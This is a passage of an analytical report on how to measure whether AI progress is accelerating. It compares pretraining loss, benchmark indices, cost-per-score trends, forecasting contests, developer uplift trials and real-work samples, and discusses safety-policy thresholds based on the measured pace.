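The base models improve five times as fast in 2026, but the index's growth rate doesn't change, because gains from reasoning slow at the same time. METR thinks the balance between these two sources of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI, but it presents the explanation as a hypothesis and says its notes receive less review than its reports. Researchers could test the explanation by limiting every model to the same small amount of output. If scores under that limit began to rise faster in 2026, the explanation would be much more convincing.

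There is good evidence that loss fails to reflect large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Their losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability index and o3 scored 149. At the pace of 15.5 points a year that Epoch found after April 2024, that difference represents about 17 months of progress. Much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought Anthropic large gains in capability and almost no change in loss.

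Nobody knows how much a given fall in loss improves a model's abilities, either. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Some may appear only below a particular loss, as Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found for several tests in 2024, so a small fall can matter a great deal at one level and hardly at all at another. Even if the measurements were perfect, then, a sevenfold change in the slope of loss would not be a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

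OpenAI's loss record and METR's November findings about Anthropic therefore do little to confirm each other. The trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores changes slope in October 2025, while the clearest change in loss is at OpenAI in February 2026 and has no counterpart in the benchmark indices. AI assistance with research could have contributed to both changes, but so could two separate events, the spread of reinforcement learning to Anthropic and the end of OpenAI's trouble with pretraining.

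### Thresholds that depend on the measured pace

The disagreement matters in practice because a doubling of the pace can meet the threshold for stronger precautions in Anthropic's safety policy if automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company compares the current or expected pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

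METR's main estimate is so close to the threshold of two that the choice of models can decide whether it passes, even though that choice doesn't change what Anthropic's models can do. The ratio of 1.4 for all developers is well below two, and so is the 1.63 that dprkay gets by allowing for a jump at Mythos. The line without Mythos gives a ratio well above two.

The baseline matters as much. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was late to benefit from reinforcement learning, so its earlier pace was slow compared with OpenAI's at the time. A late adopter can double its pace by catching up, while a company that had already sped up in 2024 would have to improve much faster to double its pace again. The condition about automated research should prevent such a false alarm, but it requires only a plausible cause, and most of the evidence about the cause at Anthropic is secret.

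A company that builds its own index could also affect the result through its choice of benchmarks, even unintentionally. Keeping saturated tests would flatten the recent trend and delay reaching the threshold. Adding tests of skills that training has recently focused on would make the trend steeper. So would adding tests whose scores rise more sharply with ability, unless the index fully corrected for the difference.

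OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on loss. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Such limits have a real advantage over a threshold for acceleration because they apply to a level rather than a speed, so nobody has to agree on a baseline or the date of a break.

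But a limit on loss alone would be easy to get around. A limit set at GPT-4o's loss would have allowed o3, which scores 22 points higher on the capability index. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would use the wait to find better training methods. Once allowed to resume, they could then quickly pass the old limit.

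Limits on training compute have a different weakness, because advanced models can fall below them. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, which a limit at 10²⁶ would not have stopped. Loss would reflect better training methods even if they used no extra compute, provided they improved the base model.

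Companies would also have to agree on the text and on how to correct for different tokens, because a loss of 0.5 on one company's code can't be compared with 0.5 on another's. If each chose its own text, a company near the limit could pick material that its models predict badly. Pachocki's "other measurements" could include a benchmark index, which would catch a model like o3. But a company could stay under the limit by leaving out the tests on which its models improved most.

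## Which measures of AI progress resist these problems?

The problems described so far suggest five tests for any measure that someone uses to show that AI is speeding up:

- Its makers fixed the target before they knew the results.
- Its unit means something outside the test, as hours and dollars do.
- The best models are still far from its ceiling.
- A written rule decides which models count.
- Old and new models face the same items.

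It is hard for a measure to pass all five. Comparing models over several years requires keeping the same items, but the longer those items stay in use, the more likely they are to leak into training data.

### The price of a fixed score

In 2005 Eric Drexler suggested tracking technology through capabilities such as the cost of computation. A close equivalent for AI is the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark. Unlike the score, this cost can keep changing after models reach the test's maximum.

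Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

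The cost of reaching a given score fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The rate depends even more on the score's age, meaning how long ago models first reached it. The cost falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. An analyst who follows a single score will therefore see a slowdown, while one who switches from two-year-old scores to new ones will see the rate jump from 4.7-fold to 75-fold a year, even if the underlying pattern hasn't changed. To detect a real speed-up, an analyst would have to compare scores at the same age.

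Economists who measure prices across the whole market get much lower rates. They use a hedonic index, which estimates what a model of constant quality would have cost at each date, based on all the models on sale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) holds a capability score inferred from many benchmarks constant. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also adjusts for speed and other features, and gives more weight to heavily used models.

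| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Since 2023 | Lowest cost of a given score | 92% (13-fold) |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | February 2024 to October 2026 | List price per token, weighted by use | 71% (3.4-fold) |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | List price per token, unweighted | 40% (1.7-fold) |

Even among the cheapest models, the rate at which prices fall depends on the level of capability considered. Zhu found that the lowest price per token fell by 37 per cent a year among models of at least middling capability, and by 57 per cent a year among more capable ones. At the same price per token, a model that needs fewer tokens also costs less per question. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen at all, although the token counts all came from the summer of 2026.

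Price indices also move in steps. In Zhu's index, half of the total change came in two months when important new models appeared, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Measuring from one month later reduces the yearly fall from 40 to 35 per cent.

All these figures reflect what companies charge, which can fall because of competition or investor subsidies as well as better technology. They also can't show whether the best models are improving faster, since the price of reaching an old score could keep falling even if those models stopped improving.

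### Contests on questions about the future

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question about an event that hasn't happened yet. The forecasting website Metaculus puts such questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and to bots, which are programs built around language models. A typical question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

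Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of the best ten bots, as a team, against the professionals. Zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Contest | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot team's score | −11.3 | −8.9 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −1.25 | −0.26 |

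The gap has nearly closed since mid-2025, and in the last two results it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate contest.

But measuring progress from the low point of −20 exaggerates it. The first four results have no clear trend, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true level could have been −15 throughout. In that case they gained about 14 points by spring 2026, not 19. There was also no comparison with professionals between mid-2025 and spring 2026, so the scores can't show whether the improvement was steady or sudden.

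Metaculus forms its bot team from the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't join through lucky guesses on the questions used to score the team. The score also depends heavily on the team's size. In summer 2026, the best ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The questions in Metaculus's forecasting contest for bots change every season. Newer models can't be tested fairly on old questions, because their training data may include the outcomes, but older models can be tested on new ones. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt and different models. OpenAI's o3 scored 8.5 against the other bots and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, with wide margins of error. Metaculus's o3 bot had come second in the whole contest in mid-2025, but it missed the top twenty in spring 2026. So part of the bots' progress probably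 came from improvements their builders made, such as better research tools.

Forecasting scores also lack an absolute unit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that predicting every sunrise correctly wouldn't be impressive, so forecasters can only be ranked against one another. If the professionals improve as fast as the bots, the gap between them will stay the same and hide the progress of both.

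### Trials of how much AI speeds up work

A randomised trial can measure the effect of AI in hours saved. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who chose tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

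In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now worked 18 per cent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones worked 4 per cent faster. Both confidence intervals included no effect, running from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower for the returning developers and from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower for the new ones.

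METR considers even this change unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, perhaps partly because METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

This selection effect can completely hide growth in the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to nine hours and the other five to two, a saving of 45 per cent. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will show a saving of 10 per cent. A year later, better AI cuts eight tasks to two hours and two to nine, a saving of 66 per cent. If the developer again holds back the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will still show 10 per cent.

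In METR's newer design, every participant uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

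Because nobody has to work without AI, this design removes the main reason for refusing to take part. METR could also repeat the task with later models. But one task is weak evidence about research in general, and the ratio depends on the point of comparison. If the last few hours bring only tiny improvements, a slightly better result can look like a large saving of time.

Surveys are cheaper than trials but less reliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that survey respondents thought AI was multiplying the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. For March 2025, they estimated that it had multiplied value by 1.3. METR's trial from about that time had found that AI slowed people down, although the trial involved different people and measured time instead of value. METR's staff, who knew about such discrepancies, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

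### Samples of real work

Another approach is to give models work that people do for a living. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals averaging fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model of 2025 matched or beat the human expert on just under half of the tasks, about three times the share for models from 2024. It cautions that the graders often disagreed.

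Like other percentages, a share of wins flattens as it nears 100%, so it can make steady improvement look like a slowdown. Zhu's data include GDPval scores for only eleven of 782 models.

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that none met the standard expected of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is a reason not to treat the index as a measure of job performance. But a pass mark that no model reaches can't show how fast models are approaching it.

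For programming, a natural standard is whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Counting only acceptable solutions lowers the trend but needn't change its growth rate. If the accepted share of passing solutions stayed at half while the pass rate rose from 40 to 80 per cent, usable solutions would rise from 20 to 40 per cent, still a doubling. If the accepted share instead rose from a quarter to a half, usable solutions would quadruple, from 10 to 40 per cent. To find out whether the share had changed, the same maintainers would have to judge solutions from old and new models without knowing which model wrote each one.

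Epoch AI measured code that maintainers had already accepted. It analysed 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026, and asked three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Individual contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on a small but growing share of their days. Hours of engineering work are a meaningful unit with no ceiling, but these hours are the models' guesses, and a project run by an AI company is not typical.

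More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI made programmers more productive, but the firms' output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, checking the code was the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A real speed-up in AI's coding ability can therefore be hard to see in a firm's output.

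Figures for AI use at work cover everyone's tasks, whichever model they use. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 21 per cent of US workers used AI for at least some of their work in late 2025, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI, at work or elsewhere, had more than doubled. But people also adopt tools because they get cheaper or because an employer buys them. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, so it would accelerate at first even if the models never improved.

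### Repairing an index of many tests

An analyst who has only benchmark scores can remove some of the selection effects. One way is to give every model a common set of questions, called anchor items. The analyst estimates how hard these questions are and how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones, then keeps those values fixed while fitting the other tests relative to them.

Zhu did something similar with published scores. Zhu's rule, written beforehand, was that a benchmark could be an anchor if it had at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and at least ten from models released after, and if the later models' scores still varied enough to tell those models apart. Ten benchmarks qualified. Zhu then checked whether models of equal overall ability did equally well on each anchor regardless of when they came out. Six anchors failed, possibly because their questions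 had leaked into training data.

Dropping the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But under one standard correction for measurement error, the estimated annual fall in prices shrank from 53 to 30 per cent. Any claim of acceleration depends on the distances between models, which were uncertain even though the ranking was reliable.

Anchors can't correct for leaked questions and may spread the leak's effect across the whole scale. They also can't include models that companies have withdrawn or determine which skills should count.

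The ADeLe project deals with the mix of skills by rating tasks before looking at how models perform on them. The ADeLe team objects that a model's score on the Epoch index depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. ADeLe instead uses 18 scales, which cover reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge, among other things. Experts wrote a guide to each scale, describing what a task at each level demands. The analyst rates every question on all 18 scales and works out how often a model succeeds at each level.

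Ratings of what each question demands show whether newer tests require more reasoning than older ones, and they let analysts compare models on equally demanding questions. Test names are a poor substitute for these ratings, because for nine of the 14 benchmarks examined, none of the abilities that the designers claimed to measure matched those that the ratings identified.

The team used the ratings to predict which questions 15 models would get right on unfamiliar kinds of task. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the question it got right a higher chance of success 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time.

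ADeLe's first version dates from March 2025, and its team says it needs updating for today's much stronger models. The levels on its 18 scales may not be equally spaced, and combining the scales into a single trend requires deciding how much each should count.

A simpler check is to drop each benchmark in turn, re-estimate the index, and see how much the slopes before and after the supposed break change. If removing one test makes the break disappear, that test was responsible. The check works badly when several tests share a bias. If five of an index's ten benchmarks favour reasoning, removing any one of them still leaves four. The analyst should also drop whole groups, such as all the mathematics tests or everything released since 2024. Even a break that remains after every removal could come from a bias that all the benchmarks share.

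### Deciding before the data arrive

Survival analysis keeps unsolved tests in the count, but it needs complete records. Researchers could register every new benchmark on release, along with the score that will count as solving it, and then record either the date a model reached that score or the date they last checked. Even so, the method can't correct for hard tests that people stop running, or show whether designers have started to set easier targets.

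An analyst can also name the date of the break and the shape of the curve in advance. The plan should say which models to include, how to measure the fit and what result would count as a speed-up. With one date, a test at the usual 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. An analyst who tries 20 independent dates and reports the best has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. (Neighbouring dates on a real trend aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower.)

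Zhu's index shows the value and limits of naming everything in advance. A rule written beforehand kept August 2026 in the data, but Zhu overruled it after seeing that month's large change, because the August prices came from a different source and nearly all the listings had changed. The decision lowered the estimated yearly fall from 52 to 40 per cent. It was probably right, but readers can judge it only because Zhu published the original rule and both results. Naming everything in advance wouldn't have corrected the August data, and it can't make up for a badly chosen set of benchmarks.

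### How the measures compare

The table applies the five tests to each measure in its current form. "Partly" means the measure passes in some versions or with a significant exception. Selection is less likely to distort the trend in a measure that does well on these tests, but such a measure doesn't necessarily capture what AI can do. Use at work, for example, passes every test but measures adoption rather than ability.

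| Measure | Target fixed in advance | Unit with outside meaning | No nearby ceiling | Models included by rule | Same items for old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fixed score | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting contests | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trials of speed-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Samples of real jobs | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Code that maintainers would accept | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
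| Use at work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed lists of open problems | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Stockfish and nanoGPT records | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single benchmark scores | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| METR's time horizon | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
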